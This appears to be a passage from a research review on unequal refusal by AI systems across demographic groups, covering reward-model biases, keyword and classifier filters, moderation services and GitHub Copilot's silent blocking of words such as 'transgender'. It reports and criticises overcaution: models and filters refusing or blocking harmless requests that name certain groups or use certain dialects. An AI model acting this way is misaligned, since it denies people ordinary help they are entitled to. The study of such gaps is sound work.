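The Portuguese results are inconclusive. The order of the groups stayed much the same, but this may be because models carried over what they had learned from English or because Portuguese data focus on similar groups, since race is the most common target there too. Caste would be a better test, because Indian datasets often cover it and MiJaBench doesn't. If American data are responsible, models should often fail to refuse attacks on lower castes, even those as blatant as the attacks on Black people that they refuse.

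An experiment by Brito and colleagues is evidence against the idea that models can only memorise names. They trained Llama 3.2 1B to prefer refusals, using attacks on every group except Native Americans. Its defence rate for Native Americans still rose from 32% to 73%, so a group can gain protection without appearing in the safety data. The model may have learned to recognise hate in general, or just the style of the attacks, which was the same for all groups. It may also have become more likely to refuse everything, but Brito and colleagues had no harmless prompts with which to check this.

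Several other explanations fit the ranking, including how often a group appears in pretraining text. A model that has seen many insults and stereotypes about a group may recognise a disguised attack on it more easily, even if the safety prompts are balanced. Researchers could test this by asking the model to label the same texts as hateful or not. If it recognises hate against Chinese people as reliably as hate against Mexicans but refuses it less often, poorer recognition is not the cause.

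The skew could also reflect whom people attack. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports that targets were very unevenly distributed in a corpus of 39,565 social media posts, and links this to how online hate tends to focus on characteristics such as race and gender. Safety data that match real attacks would then be uneven no matter where their creators lived.

Unequal refusals might also come from deliberate policy, if a developer sets stricter rules for some groups or adds training prompts about a group after public criticism. Al Hasan and Biswas found that overall rates of false and missed refusals were more stable within a model family than between families. False refusals on ToxiGen, for example, rose only from 6.6% in Llama 2 7B to 8.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, while Qwen models kept low rates throughout. They take this to suggest that developers' choices after pretraining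 matter more than model size. With so few models per family, however, the differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for false refusals and 0.14 for missed ones). Reusing the same safety data could also keep a developer's rates stable, so this stability can't show whether policy or data is the cause.

Finally, the ranking may partly reflect the test, since Brito and colleagues started from different hateful texts for each group.

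Olmo 3 would allow a more direct test, because its training data are public. Researchers could measure what share of the training prompts naming each group were answered with a refusal, then compare those shares with the model's refusal rates on matched prompts. They could also add harmless prompts about one group to the data, retrain the model and see whether refusals change only for that group.

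## What reward models learn about group names and dialects

If a reward model scores refusals differently when a prompt names a particular group, the language model trained with it could refuse requests about that group more often. Three studies have found that reward models' scores change with group names, dialects or statements of identity. All three measured scores, not refusals, so they are evidence about a possible cause of refusal gaps.

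### When a biased score changes the refusal rate

At the optimum of reinforcement learning from human feedback, where β is again the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model,

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

where r is the answer's score. Z is the sum of old probability × e^(r/β) over all possible answers to the same prompt, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

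Suppose a harmless question has only two possible answers, a helpful one and a refusal, and the model starts out refusing 10% of the time. When the question is about group A, the helpful answer scores 2 and the refusal scores 1. For group B, the reward model takes 1.5 points off any answer that contains the group's name. The helpful answer drops to 0.5, but the refusal, "I can't help with that", doesn't contain the name and still scores 1. With β at 1, the helpful answer now has a weight of 0.9 × e^0.5 = 1.48 and the refusal has 0.1 × e^1 = 0.27, so the new refusal rate is 0.27 / (1.48 + 0.27), or about 15%. For group C, the name in the question takes 1.5 points off both answers, so the refusal rate is the same as for group A.

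| Question about | Helpful answer's score | Refusal's score | Refusal rate, β = 1 | Refusal rate, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4% | 0% |
| Group B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 15% | 94% |
| Group C | 0.5 | −0.5 | 4% | 0% |

Groups A and C have the same refusal rates, even though the reward model scores every answer about group C 1.5 points lower. The reduction shrinks each answer's weight and Z by the same factor, so it cancels out. Lower scores for a group therefore change its refusal rate only if they change the difference between the refusal's score and the helpful answer's.

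When β is small, the model almost always gives whichever answer scores higher. Group B's refusal rate jumps to 94% because the penalty was just large enough to put the refusal ahead. If the helpful answer had scored 3 instead of 2 before the penalty, it would have stayed ahead and the model would almost never refuse. With a small β, a biased reward model would therefore mainly affect requests for which helping and refusing get similar scores.

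### Group names with very low scores

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

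In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, "blacks" was among the lowest-scoring tokens, along with slurs, "Hitler" and "murderers". In a Llama model from the same developer, "homosexuals" scored second-lowest, among fragments of computer code. Both words scored about 2.8 standard deviations below the average token. Neither word is a sensible answer to the question, but most other tokens aren't either, and nearly all of them scored higher.

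Many people find "blacks" and "homosexuals" offensive as nouns, so the scores may reflect the choice of word more than the group. In a second test with more neutral wording, Christian and colleagues had the reward models rank more than 7,000 items from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. The site's users ranked "Black people" about 200th, but its average rank across the ten models was 6,591. The site's users are not a representative sample, and they see pictures that the reward models don't. The models also ranked "Human sexual activity" far lower than people did (about 5,900th against 45th), so they may give low scores to sensitive topics in general.

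A search for the lowest-scoring short answers in the small Gemma reward model found "Jews" both when the question asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. The low scores on both questions look more like a penalty for mentioning the group at all than simple learned hostility toward Jews, which should have produced a high score on the second question. In the one-word test, noncommittal answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both questions.

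This resembles group B in the example, where a penalty on the name lowers the scores of helpful answers but not of refusals. However, a one-word answer is an extreme case. A name might lower an answer's score far less in a paragraph that gives it a harmless context.

Christian and colleagues suggest that these names have low scores because they appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training examples. This is a hypothesis, since they did not count the names, and developers document the training data poorly. It requires the names to be more common in rejected answers than in preferred ones. A name in the prompt is not enough, because both answers share the prompt. The imbalance could arise if raters often preferred a refusal that didn't name the group to an insult that did.

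Chehbouni and colleagues found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more frequent in the red-team part of Anthropic's preference data, which is consistent with this. However, they compared types of conversation rather than comparing preferred answers with rejected ones. Some of the bias may also predate the preference data, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in reward models' values to their base models.

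Reward models also differ a good deal from one another. On the EloEverything items, the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.55 (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings), so a penalty found in one model may be absent from another.

### African American Language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested how 17 reward models handle African American Language (AAL). They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a public test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and converted the prompts and answers into AAL using fixed grammar and spelling rules. A reward model is right when it scores the better answer higher. Average accuracy fell by 4 points, from about 78% to 74%. All 17 models did worse on AAL, by 1 to 7 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

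Some of the new errors involved refusals. When a user asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a number. In the AAL version, the answer with the number scored higher. Some models also made the opposite error after translation, scoring a refusal above a helpful answer to questions about what identity theft is, where to have a sick dog put down and how to "kill the lights" in a room. Training on such scores could produce more missed refusals and more false refusals. But these are selected examples, and Mire and colleagues do not report how many of the errors involved refusals, so the 4-point drop does not measure the size or direction of a refusal gap.

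The test also changed the dialect of the answers, not only that of the prompts. The questions about the dog and the lights were worded identically in both versions, so the changed wording of the answers must have caused those errors. To find out how AAL speakers would fare with a chatbot that replies in mainstream English, researchers would need to translate only the prompt and compare the scores of an unchanged refusal and an unchanged helpful answer. Mire and colleagues paired AAL prompts with mainstream answers, but compared those with AAL answers to the same prompts. All 17 models scored the mainstream answers higher.

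Another experiment compared the scores of whole texts in AAL and mainstream English, without having the models pick the better answer. The results depended on where the AAL texts came from.

| Source of the AAL text | Models favouring mainstream English | Models favouring AAL | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written | 6 | 9 | 2 |

Most reward models showed a moderate to large preference for mainstream English over African American Language (AAL) only on machine-translated text, where Cohen's d (the difference relative to the spread of scores) ranged from 0.44 to 1.03. On the 2,365 human-written pairs, no preference for mainstream English exceeded 0.34, and the strongest preference in either direction was for AAL (0.65).

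Unnatural spelling could explain much of the penalty on African American Language (AAL) texts. The spelling rules used to convert texts into AAL produce forms such as "deh" for "the" and "pussen" for "person". AAL-speaking students rated social media posts converted with these rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Reward models may penalise such spellings as they do any other errors. To test this, researchers could give the same texts equally odd spellings that belong to no dialect.

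The weakness of the human-written pairs is that most are tweets, which Mire and colleagues had to score without a prompt, although reward models are trained on answers to prompts. A looser analysis of the human-written texts was less favourable to AAL, with scores falling in nine of the 17 models as texts became more AAL-like. That analysis did not compare matched pairs, so differences in content could have affected the result.

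The lower accuracy could also come from a shortage of AAL in the training data. Mire and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the public preference datasets used to train 13 of the models. The average AAL score for each model's data was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAL texts. A reward model trained on little AAL may score it less reliably, which would fit the errors in both directions.

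### Statements of identity before an answer

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models on several preference datasets and then placed a label such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." in front of the answers. Because the labels came before the answers and not the prompts, they describe whoever is answering, so this is not a test of user groups. Kumar and colleagues used two measures:

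auto-influence = share of comparisons won by a label − 0.5

cross-influence = accuracy with labels − accuracy without labels

The auto-influence test compares two answers that are identical except for their labels, so an unbiased model should score 0 and a model that always favours the label scores 0.5. The cross-influence test puts one label on the better answer and another on the worse one to see whether the labels can reverse the ranking.

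A Llama 2 7B reward model trained on comments from Reddit's legal advice forum scored comments labelled "I am a woman" higher than unlabelled ones in 98.8% of comparisons. For "I am a man", the figure was about 90%. Comments labelled "I am black" scored higher than those labelled "I am white" in 79% of comparisons. The labels could also outweigh the content of the advice. When the worse answer had the woman label and the better one had none, the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from its usual 79%.

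The direction of the bias depended on the training data.

| Training data | Gender labels, highest score first | Race labels, highest score first | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, legal advice | Woman, man, none | Black, Hispanic, white, none | Up to 18 points lower for gender, 15 for race |
| Reddit, human resources | Woman ahead of man and none | Similar, but less consistent | As low as 47%, with "man" on the better answer and "woman" on the worse |
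| Anthropic HH | None, woman, man (the last two close) | None and white, Hispanic, Black | About 10% on average |

Kumar and colleagues attribute the bias mostly to the preference data, because different base models developed similar preferences after training on the same data. Unlabelled answers may have done well because Anthropic's answers are machine-written and a personal introduction looks out of place in them. That would not explain why "I am white" beat "I am black".

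The connection to refusals is weak because chatbots don't normally state their race at the start of an answer, and giving legal advice on Reddit is very different from deciding whether to refuse. Labels had a much smaller effect in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, which is closest to that decision. Kumar and colleagues reduced the effect by retraining with randomly assigned labels, so it is not a fixed property of reward models.

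### From scores to a trained model

The formula requires the difference between a refusal's score and a helpful answer's score for each group, which none of these three studies reports. Researchers could measure it on matched prompts without training a language model. *Let Them Down Easy!* made a similar comparison using six evaluators (five reward models and GPT-4o), but varied the user's stated motive instead of a group. On harmless-looking questions, adding a malicious motive shifted most evaluators' preference from full or partial compliance to refusal. On harmful-looking ones, two of the reward models scored full compliance highest regardless of motive, while the others ranked it lower. The same group bias could therefore affect refusals very differently depending on the reward model.

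Other experiments have trained language models on biased rewards, though none counted refusals. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) first measured how the Skywork reward model scored identical answers to prompts that differed only in race or gender. The answer scored higher with the white version of the prompt than the Black version in 69% of comparisons, and higher with the male version than the female one in 74%. The average advantage was about 0.24 in both cases. This kind of bias, which affects group C in the example, cancels out because their training method compares only answers to the same prompt.

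A smaller bias did not cancel out. Answers the language model wrote for the white version of a prompt scored 0.33 points higher with that version than with the Black one, but answers written for the Black version scored only 0.15 points higher with the white one. The reward model scored answers higher when they suited the group in the prompt, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. If more cautious answers scored higher in this way for one group, training could produce a refusal gap.

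Demir and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people, and trained it further with this reward model. Reinforcement learning made its answers more helpful but increased the differences between groups in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. It also led to more stereotypes, differences in tone and unrequested comments about race or gender. Changing the reward calculation so that training compared answers across the two versions of a prompt slowed the growth of these differences but did not stop it, which suggests that the rewards were partly responsible. But the trained model showed less bias than before reinforcement learning on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, so the result depends on the measure.

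Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, provide clearer evidence of cause and effect, because they introduced the bias themselves. They took preference labels for job recommendations and reversed an increasing share of those that went against gender stereotypes. They then trained reward models on the altered labels, used them to select the best of several candidate answers, and fine-tuned language models on the selected answers. As the share grew, the language models recommended stereotypical jobs more often, and the bias spread to film recommendations, which were not in the training data. Reinforcement learning might pass on more or less of the bias than this selection method.

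Correcting a reward model can also change the language models trained with it. *BiasReducer* (2026) edited a reward model to remove its preference for long and flattering answers, and models trained with the edited version became less wordy and less sycophantic.

Chehbouni and colleagues found large refusal gaps in models trained on preference data, but they first fine-tuned the models on example answers and then used DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. Their results therefore can't show how much of the gaps came from the preferences.

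Developers don't always rely on the reward model alone to judge refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) sets the reward on harmless prompts to the average of a reward model's score and a separate GPT-5-mini score that discourages refusals. To cause refusals of these prompts, a group bias in the reward model would have to outweigh the second score.

Fixed reward rules can also introduce bias. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a rule that gives 2.0 points for refusing a request labelled ambiguous and 0.5 for answering it. If labellers marked harmless requests about one group as ambiguous more often than similar requests about another, this rule would train the model to refuse requests about the first group more often, even though the rule never mentions groups.

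## Keyword lists and safety classifiers, in training data and around the model

Keyword filters and safety classifiers remove text from training data, and they block requests to the finished model and answers from it. Most of the studies below measured what filters removed or flagged, not refusals. Reports about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, come closest to describing refusals, but they are from individual users.

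### A keyword list in training data

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of a keyword filter on C4, a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that developers used to train T5 and other early language models. The filter dropped every page that contained a word on a public list of "bad" words, such as "sex", "porn" and various slurs. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

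This step cut C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of 8%. It removed a larger share of the tokens, 21% (from 198 billion to 156 billion), probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's variety of English with a topic model that had learned from 60 million tweets and US census data.

| Variety of English | Pages removed by the list |
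|---|---|
| African American Language (AAL) | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Some of this difference may come from the topic model. If it treated swear words as signs of AAL, it would have been more likely to classify pages with listed words as AAL.

The list also explains only part of why C4 contains so little AAL. After filtering, 0.07% of the pages were in AAL, or about 255,000. Undoing the 42% loss gives about 440,000 pages out of 395 million, still only 0.11%. Most of the shortage therefore existed before the list was applied. AAL may be rare on the web pages that C4 draws on, or earlier cleaning steps may have removed it. One of those steps dropped any page to which a language detector assigned less than a 99% probability of being in English.

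Dodge and colleagues also searched for mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a sample of removed pages, 22% of those containing "lesbian" and 36% of those containing "gay" were not offensive or sexual, and several of the removed pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. The list removed a lot of sexual material, but in a larger sample only 31% of the removed pages belonged to mainly sexual clusters. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics.

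These results are dated. T5 is older than the chatbots that refuse requests, and Dodge and colleagues studied its training text but did not measure any model's refusals.

### Training a model away from toxic text

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, studied the effects on the model itself. They tried four ways of making GPT-2, another early model, less toxic. One continued its training on harmless comments only, and another had it write ten texts and kept the one a classifier rated least toxic. The other two steered its choice of words as it wrote. All four depended on online comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless.

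The main measure was perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAL as on white-aligned English. With the other steering method, at the strongest setting Xu and colleagues plotted, the ratio was almost 400.

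Crowdworkers then compared the altered models' continuations of tweets with those of the original GPT-2. All the altered models were more likely to go off topic when the tweet was in AAL. Li and colleagues counted a change of subject as a refusal in their study of GPT-3.5, so this result is the closest the experiment came to measuring a refusal gap. But GPT-2 was not trained to refuse, and the altered models may have gone off topic simply because they could no longer follow the text.

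### Pretraining filters now

Developers still filter pretraining data, but many filters are now trained classifiers. A classifier can in principle keep a medical page that contains the word "sex", because it scores the text as a whole. It can also learn to react to mentions of groups that are not on any word list.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audited pretraining filters and guardrails, the filters that developers place around finished models. Both flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans too often, even though organisations on different continents had trained them on different definitions of harm. People would have kept the text in 88.5% of the cases that a pretraining filter flagged and in 91.3% of those that a guardrail flagged.

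These percentages are shares of the flagged text, whereas a false positive rate is a share of all harmless text. Suppose 5,000 of a million pages are harmful and a filter catches 4,000 of them. If 88.5% of the pages it flags are harmless, it flags about 34,800 pages, including 30,800 harmless ones, which are only 3% of all harmless pages. A developer might accept that loss overall without noticing that it is much higher for pages about transgender people.

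The effect of such losses on refusals is uncertain. A model trained on few harmless pages about a group has fewer examples to offset the hateful prompts in its safety training, which could lead to false refusals. Training on fewer insults may also make a model worse at recognising them, which could lead to missed refusals. Testing this would require training the same model on filtered and unfiltered text, giving both versions the same safety training, and comparing their refusals on matched prompts.

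A classifier could have a more direct effect if developers also use it to sort prompts for safety training. If it labels harmless prompts about gay people as unsafe, and developers pair unsafe prompts with refusals, they will be training the model to refuse those harmless prompts.

### How names and dialects become signs of toxicity

Xu and colleagues trace the bias in toxicity classifiers to two causes, citing Dixon and colleagues (2018) and Sap and colleagues (2019). One is that many toxic comments attack minorities, so the names of these groups are unusually common in the toxic part of the training data. A classifier can then treat a group's name itself as a sign of toxicity, as *SS-BERT* (2021) explains.

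For a classifier that only counted words, the effect of a name would be

odds of toxicity with the name = odds without it × (share of toxic comments containing the name / share of harmless comments containing it)

Suppose 10% of comments are toxic (odds of 1 to 9), and a group's name appears in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of harmless ones. The name multiplies the odds by 6, which raises the estimated chance of toxicity from 10% to 40%, still below a cut-off of 50%. If the comment also contains a mildly rude word that doubles the odds, the estimate reaches 57% and the classifier flags it. With the rude word but without the name, the estimate is only 18%.

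Real classifiers process the words together, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but they don't always use the context well. *SS-BERT* cites a study in which a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, gave too much weight to identity terms and neglected the words around them. The imbalance in the data can also be large. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that 85% of the sentences in HateXplain that contained a neutral word for a marginalised group were labelled "hate speech". One remedy is to add harmless comments that name these groups.

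The other cause is that crowdworkers who label the comments may mistake harmless AAL for toxic text if they don't know AAL well, as Xu and colleagues explain, citing Sap and colleagues. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. With all five sets, the classifiers labelled AAL tweets abusive substantially more often than tweets in standard American English. The difference could partly reflect what the tweets said, but Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report a high rate of false positives on AAL. They add that models tend to amplify the bias in their training labels.

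An ordinary accuracy test can't detect this problem. Suppose raters wrongly label 15% of harmless AAL tweets as toxic and 5% of other harmless tweets. A classifier that copies the raters exactly will wrongly flag harmless AAL tweets at three times the rate of other harmless tweets. But if the same raters labelled the test data, its measured accuracy will be 100%.

More recent evidence suggests that some filters react to features of a dialect and not just to unfamiliar spelling. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the text filters of image generators with prompts in several dialects and with prompts that contained a comparable amount of random typing errors. It defines the bias gap as

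bias gap = change caused by the dialect − change caused by the typing errors

where the changes are in how often a filter flags toxic or harmless prompts. Typing errors made almost no difference, while several dialects shifted the results substantially. Indian English had almost no effect, so not every departure from standard English matters. Mire and colleagues' test of reward models had no such control, so odd spellings remain a possible explanation for its results.

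### Error rates of moderation services

Companies also sell classifiers as moderation services, which take a text and return scores for categories such as hate or violence. The customer then decides what score is high enough to block the text. According to Hartmann and colleagues, OpenAI's service is also the hate-speech filter for ChatGPT.

Hartmann and colleagues tested five services between March and August 2024, so the current versions may behave differently. This table shows how often each service flagged harmless texts (false positives) and missed hateful ones (false negatives) in two of their four datasets. The hate in ToxiGen is mostly indirect, while HateXplain contains short, explicit posts.

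| Service | ToxiGen, harmless flagged | ToxiGen, hateful missed | HateXplain, harmless flagged | HateXplain, hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw) | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

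OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% is probably too low. Half of the ToxiGen texts were hateful, and to get the 70.3% accuracy that Hartmann and colleagues report, the service would have to miss about 54% of them. The other four services' error rates on ToxiGen match their accuracy. If 54% is right, OpenAI missed about as much indirect hate as Amazon.

All five services flagged far more harmless texts in HateXplain, where slurs and group names are common. All but Google missed at least half of the hateful texts in ToxiGen once OpenAI's figure is corrected. A service that relies on conspicuous words would produce this pattern. It would block a person who quotes a slur to object to it, and let through a polite sentence that calls a group inferior.

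The errors varied by group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only 200 of the 400 were hateful. So it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts, a false positive rate of at least 92.5%, compared with 39.1% for ToxiGen as a whole. It missed at most 15 of the 200 hateful texts (7.5%). Its false positive rate was also extremely high for texts about disabled people, and the highest rate for any group was 99%. Hartmann and colleagues found that, across services, too many harmless texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people were flagged. Most services often missed hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's also tended to miss hate against Asian and Latino people.

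MiJaBench ranked these groups similarly, but its English prompts also came from ToxiGen, whose hateful texts about disabled people may be harder to recognise. The similar ranking therefore doesn't show that filters caused the models' behaviour.

Error rates depend on where the customer sets the cut-off, so Hartmann and colleagues also report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. For each group, they mixed texts about that group with an equal number from the whole dataset. The table gives the results for ToxiGen.

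| Target group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 86% | 76% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Asian people | 80% | 75% | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| Black people | 68% | 66% | 66% | 87% | 75% |
| Latino people | 71% | 73% | 57% | 86% | 72% |
| Jewish people | 77% | 49% | 64% | 86% | 81% |
| Muslims | 75% | 50% | 61% | 85% | 86% |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 69% | 57% | 49% | 86% | 73% |
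| Disabled people | 80% | 41% | 68% | 93% | 82% |

OpenAI's service usually scored hateful texts higher than harmless ones for every group, but it still missed about half of the hateful texts because its cut-off was too high for indirect hate. Lowering the cut-off would catch more of it but also flag more harmless texts. Changing the cut-off would not help Google's service with texts about Jewish people, Muslims or disabled people, because its scores for those texts were close to random or worse.

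Google's results may partly reflect the test's design. For each service, Hartmann and colleagues chose the categories that best matched hate speech and used the highest score among them. A service that also scores topics such as religion or health would look far too strict if any of those topic categories were included. "Christians" and "tax" were among the words that contributed most to Google's false positives on HateXplain, which would be odd if the scores measured only hate.

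### What happens when only the name changes

Texts about different groups can differ in how hard they are to classify, so Hartmann and colleagues also swapped group names within sentences. They compared each sentence's score when it named a dominant group with its score when it named a marginalised one, using about 25,700 pairs from templates by Dixon and colleagues and 9,200 from HateXplain. Studies that measure refusals with matched prompts use the same method.

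LGBTQIA+ terms raised the hate score in every service and in both sets of sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average increase was 0.24 for "gay" but only 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. An increase of 0.24 could move a sentence from 0.30 to 0.54, past a cut-off of 0.5. Amazon's service had the strongest bias overall, against Muslim and Jewish terms, and OpenAI's showed the least bias. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score compared with "white".

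Names mattered less in hateful sentences, whose scores were already high. A classifier with this bias would therefore mainly add false positives about a group while giving it little extra protection. Google's service is again an exception. The swap showed no large bias against Muslims, even though the service's scores for texts about them were near random. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" could explain this.

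They also read about 900 false positives to find out what caused them. Neutral sentences that contained a group's name accounted for 27% of Microsoft's, 20% of Amazon's, 18% of Google's, 15% of OpenAI's and 6% of Perspective's. Between 6% and 9% of each service's false positives were counter-speech, which objects to hate. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, made up 10% of OpenAI's. But the researchers judged another 10% of OpenAI's false positives and 13% of Perspective's to be hateful, so the datasets' labels make these two services look somewhat worse than they are.

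Nearly all of these texts were posts or statements about groups, not requests to a chatbot. But Hartmann and colleagues cite one study of text that a chatbot might produce, in which Mahomed and colleagues had GPT write 3,309 plot summaries for 100 popular American television shows. OpenAI's service flagged a substantial share of the summaries. Whether a user would have seen the flagged summaries depends on what the developer does with flagged text.

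### Guard models

Chatbot developers can also use a guard model, a language model trained as a safety classifier. One of the best known is Meta's Llama Guard. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on several collections of biased text. It scored higher than any other model on ToxiGen, but its F1 scores ranged from about 90% on one collection to zero on others. It detected openly hateful or toxic text well but stereotypes poorly.

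If such a model were the only safeguard, it would let through many requests for stereotypes like those in Khorramrouz and Levy's prompts. A low score on stereotypes is not necessarily an error by Meta's standards, since a mildly worded stereotype may not violate the policy the guard model enforces. The result also compares types of text rather than groups, so the audit of guardrails in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* is better evidence on group differences.

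A chatbot can act as its own guard model. Khorramrouz and Levy describe a method called SELF-GUARD, in which a chatbot reviews its own answer and tags it as safe or harmful. A model that has learned to refuse when it sees a group's name might well make the same mistake when reviewing its own answers.

### GitHub Copilot's blocked words

Developers also put keyword filters around live systems. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), found a list of 1,170 blocked words in GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list applied to both the programmer's text and Copilot's suggestions. Besides offensive terms, it contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". The software stored the words as hashes, codes that conceal a word but let anyone check a guess. Dolan-Gavitt thought some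 entries were meant more to spare the company embarrassment than to protect users.

Programmers later reported similar problems with words about gender. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a thread on GitHub's discussion forum, one user writes that Copilot stops making suggestions when code contains words such as "gender" or "sex". Another, who works in fashion, points out that age and gender are ordinary data in that industry. Elsewhere, users have reported the same problem with names that begin with "trans", even when it is short for "transaction". Others wrote code about gender without difficulty, though some of them may have been using Copilot's chat, which is separate from its automatic suggestions.

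A developer's blog post, *GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?*, describes a more careful test. The developer made a table of Canadian cities and had Copilot write a function for each column. Copilot completed the functions for population, age, income and university education, but stalled on those for immigrants and transgender people. To check whether unusual topics were the problem, the developer added a column for data scientists, and Copilot completed that function.

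Copilot stopped only where its next suggestion would have had to contain "immigrant" or "transgender". It kept working on the other columns, even though both words were already in the table at the top of the file. This looks like a filter on suggestions, since a filter on the programmer's text should have blocked every function in the file. But this was one person's test, and the developer could only infer the cause.

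In *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, Ryan Salva, GitHub's vice president of product, writes that the company checks prompts for hate speech, sexual content, violence, signs of self-harm and relevance to programming. It also checks the model's responses for toxic language and relevance, and cuts short or discards any that fail. That would explain why programmers saw nothing instead of a refusal. GitHub's *Application card* for the suggestions mentions filters for harmful or offensive content and an instruction telling the model to refuse requests that may break its rules. Neither document mentions a word list or the word "trans", so they confirm that GitHub filters language but not that it blocks these words.

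An audit can easily miss silent blocks. Searching the developer's test for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would find no refusals, even though Copilot failed to help with two of the seven columns.

### How a filter adds to a model's refusals

Suppose a filter blocks a share f of a group's requests, and the model refuses a share m of those that get through. The total refusal rate is

total = f + (1 − f) × m

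This table applies the formula to two invented groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the filter | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| Refused by the model, out of the rest | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Total refused | 11.8% | 15.4% | 3.6 points |

The total gap is slightly smaller than the filter's because the model would have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. If the requests were all hateful and the model refused 90% of those the filter let through, the total gap would shrink to 0.4 points. A biased filter therefore matters most for harmless requests, which the model would usually answer.

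A second filter that checks answers can only block requests that the model has complied with. If it blocks a share g of those answers,

total = 1 − (1 − f) × (1 − m) × (1 − g)

With g at 1% for group A and 3% for group B, the totals rise to 12.7% and 17.9%, and the gap grows to 5.3 points.

The formula requires the model's refusal rate on the requests that pass the filter. Testing the model by itself gives its refusal rate on all requests, which may be different. Suppose that rate is 10% for both groups. If the filter blocks only requests that the model would have refused, both totals stay at 10% and the filter adds no gap. If it blocks only requests that the model would have answered, the totals are 12% and 16%. The more the filter and the model make the same mistakes, for example because both react to the same group names, the less the filter adds.

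Biases in the filter and the model can also cancel out. If the model in the first example refused 14% of group A's remaining requests instead of 10%, the combined rate of blocks and refusals would be 15.7% for group A and 15.4% for group B. An audit of the whole system would find almost no gap, even though the filter blocks group B three times as often and the model refuses group A more. Only a test with the filter switched off, as Google allows for Gemini's adjustable filters, would reveal the two biases.

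## How to tell which training stage a refusal gap comes from

Stage attribution means finding how much of a refusal gap comes from pretraining, later training or filters. The table lists five methods, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a filter on and off | Whether the gap survives without that filter | Which training stage produced the rest |
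| Comparing successive checkpoints | When the gap appears | Why it appears then |
| Crossing base models with datasets | How much depends on the base, the data and their combination | Which part of the base or the data matters |
| Changing data and retraining | Whether particular data cause the gap | Whether other models would react the same way |
| Tracing single examples | Which examples contribute most | Whether the estimate is right, until someone retrains without them |

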